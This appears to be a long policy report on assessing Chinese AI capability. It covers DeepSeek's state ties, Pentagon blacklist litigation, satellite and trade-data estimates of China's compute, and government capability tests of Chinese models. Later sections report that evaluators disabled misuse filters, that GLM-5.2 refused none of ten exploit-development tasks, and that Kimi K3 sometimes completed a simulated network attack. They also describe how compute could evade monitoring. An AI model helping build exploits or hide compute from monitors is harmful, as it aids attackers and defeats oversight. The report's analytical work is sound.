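A tender or research paper is also not proof of a working system. Reuters couldn't establish whether all the products in the documents it reviewed had been built, The Jerusalem Post reported. The military papers that Cheung and Lau cite vary in quality. One describes a DeepSeek model as about an eighth the size of GPT-4, whose size OpenAI has never published. Specialists at an army academy reportedly thought R1 too large for small drones and V3 more compact, but the two models have the same number of parameters. Other military researchers complained of unstable tactical advice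 and tests too small to be informative. Police forces mostly used DeepSeek to draft documents.

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, found that DeepSeek had become part of the PLA's modernisation of its medical services, according to The Cipher Brief, which again shows that the military uses the model. Some of the best evidence of state direction comes from the Financial Times, which reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips. The attempt failed, and the company went back to Nvidia chips for training. The report relied on unnamed people, but if it is right, the state could influence an important technical decision and DeepSeek could still reverse it.

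### The Pentagon's list

DeepSeek is not among the companies that the Pentagon added to its list of "Chinese military companies" in June 2026. Congress created the list in section 1260H of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2021 and requires a new version every year. A company can qualify in two main ways. The PLA or certain other Chinese state bodies may own it, control it or be affiliated with it, or it may be a "military-civil fusion contributor to the Chinese defense industrial base", a category that includes companies knowingly receiving state help through programmes of the military planning apparatus.

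In 2024, Congress widened the definition to include affiliates of the agency that oversees state-owned companies and holders of the government title "Single Champion". A company could meet parts of the definition without selling anything to the PLA or letting officials direct its work.

A listed company must also operate in the United States, directly or indirectly. The Pentagon removed ten entities in June because they did not. This may be why DeepSeek is not on the list, although many Americans use its app and the Pentagon has not given a reason. DeepSeek's absence is therefore only weak evidence that the State Department official was wrong.

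The June list added 65 entities, including Alibaba, Baidu and the robot maker Unitree, according to WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026). Tencent has been on the list since 2025 (Fortune, 2026). Only one of the six developers that the NSA accused of distillation, Alibaba, is on it. The Pentagon had published a very similar version in February and immediately deleted it without explanation, so the timing of the June list probably depended on more than the evidence.

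Being listed now means lost business as well as embarrassment. Since 30 June 2026 the Pentagon has been barred from signing or renewing contracts with listed companies. From 30 June 2027 it must also stop buying their products through other suppliers, though components are exempt.

The drone maker DJI disputed whether the Pentagon had enough evidence of the company's ties to the Chinese state. The Pentagon had cited a news article as evidence that China's state planning commission recognised DJI as a "National Enterprise Technology Center", a status that brings tax breaks and subsidies. DJI was one of 1,636 companies with that status, and it objected that Volkswagen, Nissan and Nokia Bell had it too.

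A federal appeals court rejected the comparison on 14 August 2026 because nothing suggested that the Pentagon had ever considered listing those companies. Judge Garcia (2026), in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*, wrote that the law requires only evidence that a reasonable mind might accept, a threshold that "is not high". The court accepted that DJI received state help, but it sent the case back on the separate finding that DJI contributes to China's defence industry, because the lower court had relied on the unclassified record and the Pentagon had blacked out its whole explanation.

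This legal test is much looser than the standards for intelligence analysis. A court asks whether the Pentagon could reasonably have reached its conclusion, and the Pentagon doesn't have to say how likely the conclusion is or what else might explain the facts. People who cite a listing as an intelligence judgment give it too much weight.

Companies have had more success with procedural challenges. Four days after the DJI ruling, the same court held that the Pentagon should have let Hesai, which makes laser sensors for cars, see and respond to the unclassified evidence before listing the company. The Pentagon argued that a warning would give companies time to hide their ties. Judge Garcia (2026), in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense*, rejected this argument because Hesai is publicly traded and already knew that the Pentagon was interested in it. The ruling should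 improve the evidence, because companies can now correct mistakes before they are listed. It might also encourage the Pentagon to rely on classified material, which the government can show to judges in private.

Earlier that month a district judge had blocked the listing of WuXi AppTec, a drug-research company, after finding all three of the Pentagon's reasons factually deficient (Ropes & Gray (2026)).

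Alibaba sued the Pentagon in June 2026 over its listing as a Chinese military company, arguing that its board had no military affiliations and that its products were for retail, logistics and office technology, as Daily Sabah's *Alibaba sues Pentagon over 'Chinese military company' designation* (2026) reported. The company had lost dozens of Washington lobbyists because the Pentagon may not do business with contractors that use the same lobbyists as a listed company. On 26 October a judge suspended that rule for Alibaba but left the company on the list, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist*. The judge wanted to see the Pentagon's evidence before ruling on the listing, according to Fakti.bg's *Alibaba wins legal battle against Pentagon* (2026). That evidence could give the public its first detailed look at the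 government's case against a leading AI developer.

### What Beijing is trying to build

Intelligence agencies also study the state's own programmes, including national plans, state laboratories, investment funds and PLA purchases. Analysts want to know what each is meant to produce, who runs it and how many chips it has. The biggest dispute is over whether Beijing is directing a national drive for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work.

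In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended an American programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. One of its members, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. In April 2026, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told the House Select Committee on China that it was not. According to Chan (2026), Chinese policymakers want AI as a general-purpose technology for factories, hospitals, laboratories and government offices. Chan compared only China's effort to make its own chips to the Manhattan Project. Two weeks later, Lohn told the commission that China "appears to be competing in a different AI race", one for the widest possible use.

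Chan's case rests partly on published policy. The 2017 plan and the newer AI Plus initiative focus on using AI in the rest of the economy. Spending also supports the case. Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone.

Beijing's handling of chips is stronger evidence, because turning down foreign chips means giving up computing power. Washington loosened its chip export controls in late 2025, but the Commerce Secretary told senators the following April that China had not bought any of the newly permitted chips. The Cipher Brief reported that Beijing was steering its big technology companies towards domestic suppliers. A government that expected AGI soon, and thought that getting there first would be decisive, would probably have bought the chips. It might still have refused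 them if it feared that Washington would cut off the supply later.

However, DeepSeek and Alibaba both talk about reaching AGI, as Chan acknowledges, and a secret programme would not appear in a published plan. Hannas told Congress about other routes to advanced AI, including AI that learns by acting in the physical world. Chan also describes heavy state support for humanoid robots and other "embodied AI", but treats it as industrial policy that builds on China's strength in manufacturing. Hannas and Chan are interpreting much the same programmes, so more funding announcements are unlikely to settle their disagreement.

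The PLA's tenders fit Chan's account better, since many units are buying small systems from many suppliers. They don't settle the question either, because an army would buy such tools whatever the leadership thought about AGI. More telling evidence would be officials pooling several companies' chips for one project, leading researchers suddenly ceasing to publish, or an order to stop releasing model weights. When Chan testified, Chinese developers were still publishing their methods and giving their models away.

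## Chips, power and data centres

Chips are much harder to hide than a better way to train models, which a laboratory can confine to a few people and a file. A handful of companies make the advanced chips, most of these chips cross borders with customs paperwork, and once running they turn nearly all their electricity into heat. An analyst can estimate how much compute a country has by counting the chips it has obtained or by looking for the buildings, power lines and cooling equipment that large numbers of chips need, and ideally the two estimates agree.

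### From a photograph to a chip count

The fullest public account of how to identify AI data centres in satellite images is *Methodology*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Cooling units with fans, a row of backup generators and an electrical substation together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse. In China the substation is often in its own building, so analysts have to look for the cables coming out of it.

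The cooling equipment is the most useful of the three, because it must be able to remove the heat the computers give off. Epoch AI compared the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to work out how much heat a unit can remove, given the number and size of its fans. Multiplying that figure by the number of units, and allowing for heat from lighting and power supplies, gives the site's "IT power", the electricity available to the computers.

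At a Google building in Omaha, seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each implied 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the capacity listed in a permit. The method fails when the analyst misidentifies the equipment. It first gave 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, far too much for a building of that size, because the supposed cooling towers were another kind of condenser. The group thinks its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80 per cent of the time.

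In the United States, analysts can check such an estimate against many sources. Air-quality permits list the generators, grid operators announce large new customers, and builders publish the power they have contracted to supply. Six sources on the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, give figures of between 139 and 190 megawatts per building. Drones with thermal cameras can show whether the equipment is running.

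Outsiders can't openly fly drones over a site in China, and local permits are harder to find, so Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a file on a campus in Inner Mongolia, relies on smaller clues. Satellites record different colours a fraction of a second apart, so spinning fans leave coloured fringes in the picture. In August 2026 such fringes appeared on a third building with heavy cooling, and Epoch AI counted it as operating. According to a local government notice, a fourth completed its acceptance filing around 23 September.

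The file puts the three working buildings at 170 megawatts and about 81,000 H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing speed, in 8-bit arithmetic, of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. The buildings have about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

*China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, from the Spanish technology site Xataka, gives cross-checks of the power estimate. The cooling on all four buildings implied 286 megawatts, the substation 304 and the generators 230. About 76 per cent of the area's racks were reportedly occupied, which lowers the cooling figure to 217 megawatts, close to the 216 expected once the fourth building opens. The power estimate therefore has good support. Nobody outside has seen the chips, so the analysts assumed that each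 hall contains the Ascend chips Huawei was selling a few months before it opened.

### A worked example

Suppose imagery shows that a site can supply 100 megawatts to its computers, and the analyst knows nothing else. An estimate of what the site could do in one long training run needs five assumptions:

- Each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and network, so the site holds about 70,000.
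- Every rack is full.
- Each chip performs 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision.
- The chips reach 35 per cent of that speed in practice.
- They all work on one job for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds.

The total is 70,000 × 10^15 × 0.35 × 7.8 million, or about 1.9 × 10^26 operations, nearly sixty times what DeepSeek's V3 needed.

The first assumption fits the H100 well. Nvidia rates its eight-chip H100 server at up to 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1.28 kilowatts per chip. Adding the 14 per cent that Epoch AI allows for other computing equipment brings this to 1.45 kilowatts. But the assumption holds only if the 100 megawatts reaches the computers. Because of cooling and electrical losses, a site draws 1.2 to 1.4 times as much power from the grid as its computers use. If the analyst's figure comes from a power contract, the site can power only about 49,000 to 57,000 chips.

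The speed and the percentage must refer to the same precision. The 35 per cent is close to what DeepSeek's own numbers for V3 imply at 16 bits, though one company's cluster is a small sample. The other values in this table come from Horinger, the efficiency comparison that Xataka reports, and a guess at how well or badly an operator might run its chips.

| Change to the example | Operations in 90 days |
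|---|---|
| No change | 1.9 × 10^26 |
| 100 megawatts measured at the grid, with a ratio of 1.4 | 1.3 × 10^26 |
| 76% of racks full | 1.4 × 10^26 |
| Huawei chips like those at Horinger | 1.3 × 10^26 |
| Newest Nvidia chips, 2.5 times as efficient as Huawei's | 3.2 × 10^26 |
| 20% of top speed | 1.1 × 10^26 |
| 50% of top speed | 2.7 × 10^26 |

Each change is modest, but their effects multiply. Huawei chips in a three-quarters-full building at 20 per cent give about 6 × 10^25 operations, while the newest Nvidia chips in a full building at 50 per cent give about 5 × 10^26, roughly eight times as many. If the power estimate could also be wrong by a factor of 1.4 either way, the highest estimate is about sixteen times the lowest. Chip type accounts for a factor of 2.5, so a reliable report of which chips are installed would narrow the range more than another photograph would.

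### Two inventories

An estimate for a whole country requires a list of sites. The best-known public list for China is *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), by the commercial intelligence firm Strider and the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP). Strider searched documents for sites described with the Chinese terms for "intelligent computing centre" or "supercomputing centre". It kept those that were owned by a Chinese organisation, announced before March 2025, and linked by authoritative Chinese sources to machine learning or similar work.

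The search found 207 sites, of which 106 were operating and 101 had only been announced. Two are abroad, one in Jakarta and one in Pasig, the Philippines. Every region of mainland China except Tibet has at least one.

The list is useful for identifying sites and their owners, and it shows that announcements rose from 18 in 2023 to 64 in 2024. It is much less useful for estimating compute. Strider and SCSP added up more than 750 exaflops (an exaflop is 10^18 operations per second) and concluded that China would exceed its official target of 105 exaflops of AI compute by 2025. But about 395 of those exaflops were at unfinished sites. The rest included later phases of sites that had only partly opened, and many sites would take five to ten years to reach full capacity.

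Strider also could not establish the arithmetic precision behind most of the figures. The same problem makes Chinese notices that quote capacity in "P" hard to interpret. The number of sites with a known capacity varies within the document, from 168 to 184.

Epoch AI keeps the best current public inventory of AI data centres, though it probably undercounts China's. It lists a planned site only if construction has begun and completion looks likely, and it mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024. On 3 December 2026, Epoch estimated that the list covered 46 per cent of the world's AI compute, with a 90 per cent range of 30 to 79 per cent. Most of the listed sites are American. Data centres below 100 megawatts are easy to miss, and some larger ones are hard to spot because they have no obvious cooling equipment outside.

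A Federal Reserve (2026) note that used the group's data advised readers to treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds and left China out of its chart of planned growth. The Federation of American Scientists pointed out in *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* that the public method doesn't explain in detail how to interpret the images. The consultancy SemiAnalysis has its own model, but sells it to companies.

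### Customs records and smuggled chips

The other approach is to add up the chips a country has bought, made and smuggled in. Legal imports appear in company accounts and trade statistics. For Chinese production, analysts can start with high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that advanced AI chips need and Chinese factories struggle to make. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much of it available in 2026 as Huawei does. On its overview page, *Geopolitics of AI*, the group expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia this year.

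Smuggled chips are the hardest to count. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but selling them inside China is legal, so Chinese importers have less reason than exporters to mislead customs. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI calls this gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

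A mismatch between two countries' trade figures is also consistent with more ordinary explanations. China records imports by country of origin, so a server assembled in Malaysia and sold through Singapore may appear in one country's figures but not the other's. A surge in shipments can be just as ambiguous. Tom's Hardware reported that Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, up from $402 million a year earlier. Malaysia was also building many data centres at the time.

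Seizures and prosecutions are better evidence that smuggling happens, but they cover only detected cases. Malaysian customs stopped 72 servers worth $13 million, declared as computer components, at Kuala Lumpur airport, according to OECD's *Malaysia Seizes $13M in Smuggled AI Chips at Kuala Lumpur Airport* (2026). In a much larger case, US prosecutors in March 2026 accused three people connected to the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to ship $2.5 billion of servers to Chinese customers (Foundation for Defense of Democracies, 2026). The indictment specifically alleges delivery to China for only $510 million worth of the servers.

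C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched public records for individual transactions. It found Chinese universities and research institutes buying 56 restricted chips over about six months, and 50 shipments worth $13.4 million that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. C4ADS says this almost certainly understates the traffic. The transactions it found are a tiny fraction of the commonly cited totals, which depend heavily on modelling.

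The most recent model, in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), estimates the same quantity in two ways. The first starts with public allegations of chips leaving legitimate supply chains, which total about 280,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusts down for false or overstated claims and up for undetected smuggling. The second multiplies the number of grey-market dealers in China by how much each probably sells. The median estimates are about 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents, and blending the two gives 660,000 by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total compute.

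Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, make up nearly 90 per cent of the alleged chips. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, and Nvidia's inventory accounted for about 86,000 of them. The other 50,000 or so may have been smuggled, but no court has found that they were. The detection rate is also a guess, between 10 and 80 per cent. Its central value of 25 per cent is based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and nobody knows whether chip smugglers are caught as often as tax evaders.

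The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) had earlier estimated the traffic for 2024 alone. Its researchers found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces, with stock that implied about 100,000 H100s, but they called the data "patchy and likely unreliable". *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, then extended the CNAS figure into 2025 and put China's total at about 2.7 million H100-equivalents.

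| Estimate of smuggled chips | Period | Central figure | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | To end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The last two central figures differ by nearly half, mainly because Epoch AI assumes that more of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Nvidia's newer, faster types. The overlap between the ranges is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS estimate, and the dealer half of the newest model also borrows from it, so an error in the CNAS assumptions about dealers would affect all three.

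As a check on the 2.7 million total, a colleague at ChinaTalk who had not seen it estimated the national stock from Chinese demand for AI. ChinaTalk estimated that serving users and training models takes about 558,000 H100-equivalents and assumed that only 20 per cent of the stock is in use at any moment, which implies a total of 2.8 million.

The match is striking, but the 20 per cent figure is a judgment based on conversations and common estimates, and the author thought it could be anywhere from 10 to 30 per cent. The result would have been 5.6 million at 10 per cent and 1.9 million at 30 per cent.

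### Who is using the chips, and where

These totals do not show how much compute a particular developer can use. AI companies rent much of their capacity from cloud providers, and Epoch AI says it sometimes does not know who uses a site it has otherwise analysed well.

An analyst could also mistake a site that serves users for one that trains models. TechNode (2026), citing people familiar with the matter, reported that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a data centre it is building in Inner Mongolia. DeepSeek intends to use the chips to answer users' requests and currently has no plans to train models on them. An analyst who had only a photograph and followed the steps of the worked example would wrongly infer an enormous training run.

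Chinese developers also use chips that never enter China. In March 2025, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives of data to build models on rented Nvidia servers and take the results home, according to a Wall Street Journal story that Fortune (2025) summarised. The smuggling estimates exclude such use because US rules generally allow Chinese customers to rent chips abroad.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, reports a White House claim that Moonshot's Kimi K3, which it calls the best current Chinese model, was trained on advanced Nvidia chips rented in Thailand. If that is correct, even a complete map of the data centres in China would not have shown that training run. IFP later estimated China's access to compute in 2026 at 4.6 million H100-equivalents, including 1 million in foreign clouds, according to the Russian site ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции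 США через облака*.

Compute estimates also become a less reliable guide to capability as training methods improve. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to train a language model to a given standard had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, sixteen months from now the 100-megawatt site could match the result of this year's 90-day run in about three weeks. IFP estimates that the United States has about ten times China's compute but leads by only about eight months in models. Distillation accounts for some of this mismatch, because it lets a developer benefit from compute that a competitor paid for.

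### Watching without permission, and assessing exports

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to create ways of deliberately pacing AI development. The IFP report, written in response, argues that governments can trust an agreement to limit some kinds of AI research only if they are confident that the other side has no large undeclared data centres.

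Its Recommendation 12 is that intelligence agencies should develop ways to monitor foreign compute without the other state's cooperation. They would use satellite and infrared images, chip supply chains, intercepted communications and human sources to find out where competitors have large amounts of compute and how they are using it. The model is the way agencies track nuclear material to support international inspectors. IFP also wants technology that would let countries verify each other's declared data centres, but much of it isn't ready, and countries might reach a deal before it is.

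Finding the large sites looks feasible, given how much a small research group has done with commercial images. Agencies have better satellites and can collect information that isn't public. But a government that wanted to cheat could spread its chips over many smaller buildings, and the worked example suggests that even a 100-megawatt site could complete a substantial run in three months. The government could also use unusual cooling. Strider and SCSP describe a small data centre, publicised by its owners, that sits 30 metres under the sea off Hainan. Seawater cools it, so it has no cooling towers to count.

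Finding out how the chips are being used is much harder, for the reasons DeepSeek's plans illustrate. The comparison with nuclear material also fails here, because chips, unlike plutonium, can be used over the internet from another country. IFP suggests that meters on a data centre's power supply could identify the type of work, but the owner would have to let someone install them.

Section 709 of the Senate Intelligence Committee's bill for fiscal year 2027 would give compute estimates a more immediate use. At least 90 days before the Commerce Secretary grants a licence to export AI technology, the Director of National Intelligence would have to send the president and the congressional intelligence committees an analysis of the risks of granting it. Since January 2026, the US government has been willing to consider applications to sell Nvidia's H200 chip to China. The H200 is as fast as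 an H100 but has more memory.

A licence for 100,000 H200s would add about 2 to 5 per cent to what China already has, based on ChinaTalk's range of 1.9 to 5.6 million. It would probably be more useful to analyse who the buyer is and whether the chips would stay with that buyer. That applies to other countries too, since the committee's summary does not limit the requirement to China. A licence for a cloud company in Malaysia would raise the questions of whether the chips might be smuggled and which customers would rent them.

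The summary does not give the Director a veto. But the 90 days would delay every licence the provision covers, including those for uncontroversial buyers, and exporters are likely to object.

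## Government tests of foreign models

Analysts can use chip counts to estimate what a developer could have trained, but once the developer publishes a model's weights, a government can examine the model itself. Rivals rarely give each other this kind of access to their best work. American engineers got a close look at the Soviet MiG-25 fighter only because a pilot flew one to Japan when he defected in 1976, whereas anyone can download most of the leading Chinese models within weeks of their launch.

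Testing a model from its weights also has advantages over testing it through the developer's website. The developer never sees the questions, so it can't train its next model on them, and it can't swap in a different version or close the tester's account. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, downloads the weights from Hugging Face, a site where developers post models, and runs them on its own cloud servers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) warns that tests through the developers' own services might give different results, especially on safeguards.

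### How CAISI tests a model

In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro on nine benchmarks, each a fixed set of tasks with a marking scheme. CAISI (2026) published the results beside those of three American models, two from OpenAI and one, Opus 4.6, from Anthropic:

| Benchmark | Subject | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cybersecurity | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
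| PortBench | Software | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 63% | no result | 46% |
| FrontierScience | Science | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |
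| Overall score | | 1260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

Most of these tests are public, so a model's training text may contain the questions and answers. CAISI therefore includes two tests that it considers uncontaminated. One is PortBench, which CAISI wrote and has not released. A model must rewrite a small program in another programming language, and hidden checks measure how well the new version works. The ARC Prize Foundation supplies the other, a set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles that only a few outsiders may have seen.

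On the longer tasks the model works as an agent, running commands and reading the results, and it could raise its score simply by working for longer. CAISI prevents this with a budget of "weighted tokens". Each token the model writes counts in full, each new token it reads counts 23 per cent, and every token it reads, including repeats, counts another 2 per cent. Repeats matter because an agent rereads the whole history of its work at each step. An agent that wrote 300,000 tokens and read 20 million, of which 1 million were new, would use 300,000 + 230,000 + 400,000, or 930,000. The limit was 1 million per task on PortBench and the cybersecurity puzzles, and 500,000 on SWE-Bench Verified.

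A tester can also make a good model look bad by running it wrongly. CAISI uses the settings that the developer recommends and then checks that it can reproduce one of the developer's published scores, which for V4 was the GPQA-Diamond result. When CAISI tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2, it used an answer format that Z.ai supplied for mathematics, and scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without it. In the same test, CAISI ran the leading American models with the companies' external misuse filters switched off, so that refusals wouldn't hide what the models could do.

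### From answers to a score

CAISI combines the results with item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The chance that the model solves the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is the logistic function:

σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

If a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, its chance of solving the task is one half, and the chance rises towards 1 as ability exceeds difficulty. The curve is the same as in the Elo ratings described earlier, with a task in place of the second model. CAISI looks for the abilities and difficulties that best explain which of 35 models solved which tasks on 16 benchmarks, old and new. It gives the five subjects equal weight and divides each subject's weight equally among its benchmarks.

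A model's odds of success on a task, meaning its chance of success divided by its chance of failure, are e^(θ − δ), where θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. When two models attempt the same task, the difficulty cancels out, so the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in their abilities. CAISI scales the ability scores so that a model with a 400-point lead has ten times the odds of success.

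V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260. The 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times V4's (10^(460/400)). On a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 succeeds about 93 per cent of the time. On one that V4 solves one time in ten, GPT-5.5 succeeds about 61 per cent of the time. Each score has a margin of 28 points either way, so the true ratio is probably between 11 and 18.

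The table shows much less than a fourteenfold difference in odds, except in the row where GPT-5.5 got everything right. On the cybersecurity puzzles, scores of 71 and 32 per cent differ only about fivefold in odds. The formula describes a single task, but a benchmark includes tasks that both models nearly always solve and tasks that neither can, which shrink the difference. V4 is also closer to GPT-5.5 in some subjects than in others. A single ability score averages across subjects, so it is a poor guide to how the two models would compare on a particular one, such as repairing software.

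### From a score to eight months

CAISI estimates the lag between American and Chinese models by plotting each model's score against its release date. It draws one straight line through the models that set a new American record and another through those that set a new Chinese record. The horizontal distance between the lines is the lag in months. A simpler check gives a lag of about eight months for V4, which performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, released eight months earlier in August 2025.

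The American frontier rose from about 800 points to 1260 in those eight months, or about 57 points a month. An error of 28 points in V4's score would therefore change the lag by only about two weeks. The estimate is less certain than this suggests, because the margin of error covers chance variation within the chosen benchmarks but not the choice of benchmarks. The frontier also moves in jumps, with Opus 4.6, released in February, scoring 999 and GPT-5.5 scoring 1260 in April.

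### From DeepSeek to Kimi K3

CAISI, part of the standards institute NIST, published its first evaluation of Chinese models in September 2025. It covered DeepSeek's R1, an updated R1 and V3.1. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that they trailed American models in performance, cost, security and adoption. The detailed scores were more mixed. V3.1 solved 40 per cent of the tasks on the security benchmark Cybench, against 74 per cent for GPT-5. But it beat Anthropic's Opus 4 on both mathematics tests, and it solved 55 per cent of SWE-Bench Verified, compared with 25 per cent for R1.

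Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking followed in November. CAISI called it the most capable Chinese model at its release but only a modest improvement on V3.1, and the two scored the same on Cybench. The White House had asked CAISI to test for censorship, and the agency found that the model agreed with about 26 per cent of Communist Party talking points when questioned in Chinese and 7 per cent in English.

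V4 Pro then became the strongest Chinese model CAISI had tested, but GLM-5.2 overtook it within weeks. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI judged it about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, released the previous December, and about as capable in cybersecurity as Opus 4.6, released in February. That puts it about six months behind US models overall and four months behind in cybersecurity. Z.ai had rated its coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on PortBench, the test that Z.ai could not have seen, it scored 42 per cent against 61 for Opus 4.8. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, but it did not refuse any of the ten tasks that asked it to develop an exploit, a working attack on a software flaw.

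UK AISI measured the same thing separately. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro with closed models on 70 short security tasks, allowing five attempts at each, and on simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. It found the two open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models from most of 2025. The larger gaps came from the simulated networks, which UK AISI treats as weaker evidence because it has few of them. UK AISI also thinks its set-up slightly underestimates open-weight models because its staff didn't tune it for each one.

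In July 2026 the two institutes jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 before Moonshot had released the weights. The way Moonshot was hosting the model limited them to a few security tests. UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in a simulated attack on a corporate network, a 32-step exercise that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the strongest American models reached 28.5. The paper also reports results on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning 41 known flaws in browser software into working attacks. Kimi K3 achieved full control in none of the 41 cases, while the strongest American models did so in 20 on average.

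Models also get partial credit on ExploitBench. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, and the American models, which the institutes did not name, averaged 76 per cent (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* points out that the later steps are longer and need more specialist knowledge. A model that reaches step 17 of 32 has therefore done well under 17/32 of the work. Kimi K3 completed the whole exercise in one of its ten attempts, so it can sometimes attack a small, poorly defended network without help. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so this is little evidence of how the model would perform against well-protected targets.

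### The dispute over the V4 result

Critics of CAISI's eight-month figure focused on the benchmarks. In *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, Brand and Lambert (2026) traced most of the gap to three of them: the cybersecurity puzzles, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. Outsiders can't inspect PortBench. CAISI ran V4 on only some of the cybersecurity puzzles and estimated its results on the rest. It also averaged the ARC-AGI-2 scores differently from the official leaderboard.

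They are right that the three disputed benchmarks matter, since these carry about half the weight of the nine that V4 took. ARC-AGI-2 alone counts for as much as the three mathematics tests together, because CAISI weights subjects equally and it is the only test of abstract reasoning. On the other six benchmarks, V4 roughly matches Opus 4.6, which was then about two months old.

But those six barely distinguish between models. GPT-5.4 mini, a small, cheap model, scored within ten points of GPT-5.5 on all of them. On two of the disputed tests, those models were 37 and 39 points apart, and V4 scored close to GPT-5.4 mini. (CAISI has no ARC-AGI-2 score for GPT-5.4 mini.) The hard tests provide most of the information about frontier abilities, so leaving them out would make the models' scores similar whatever their real abilities. CAISI also says that it chose its benchmarks before it saw the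 results. The more lasting weakness is that readers can't check PortBench for themselves. CAISI has promised a detailed description, and could publish the tasks once it has written replacements.

Brand and Lambert also object to CAISI's plain agent, which gives the model a command line and a fixed budget, because developers train their models to work inside much richer coding tools. Seven months earlier, Lambert and Brand (2025), in *Latest open artifacts (#15)*, found that CAISI's scores for DeepSeek were close to DeepSeek's own on question-and-answer tests but far off on SWE-Bench Verified. CAISI accepts that its SWE-Bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other testers' and attributes this to differences in set-up and budget. CAISI does check that it can reproduce a developer's score, but it uses GPQA-Diamond, a question-and-answer test that wouldn't reveal a poorly suited agent.

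A plain agent probably limits American models too, so it isn't obvious that better tools would shrink the gap. Brand thinks the open models are closer to the frontier than Lambert does.

CAISI also has a stake in the result. Its parent, NIST, says CAISI should guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" abroad, and NIST (2026) lists tracking competition with China among its areas of focus. When the first DeepSeek results came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", as Quality Digest reported. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggested that CAISI probably had a political agenda. It added that the index kept by the testing firm Artificial Analysis showed a steady gap, while CAISI's chart showed a widening one.

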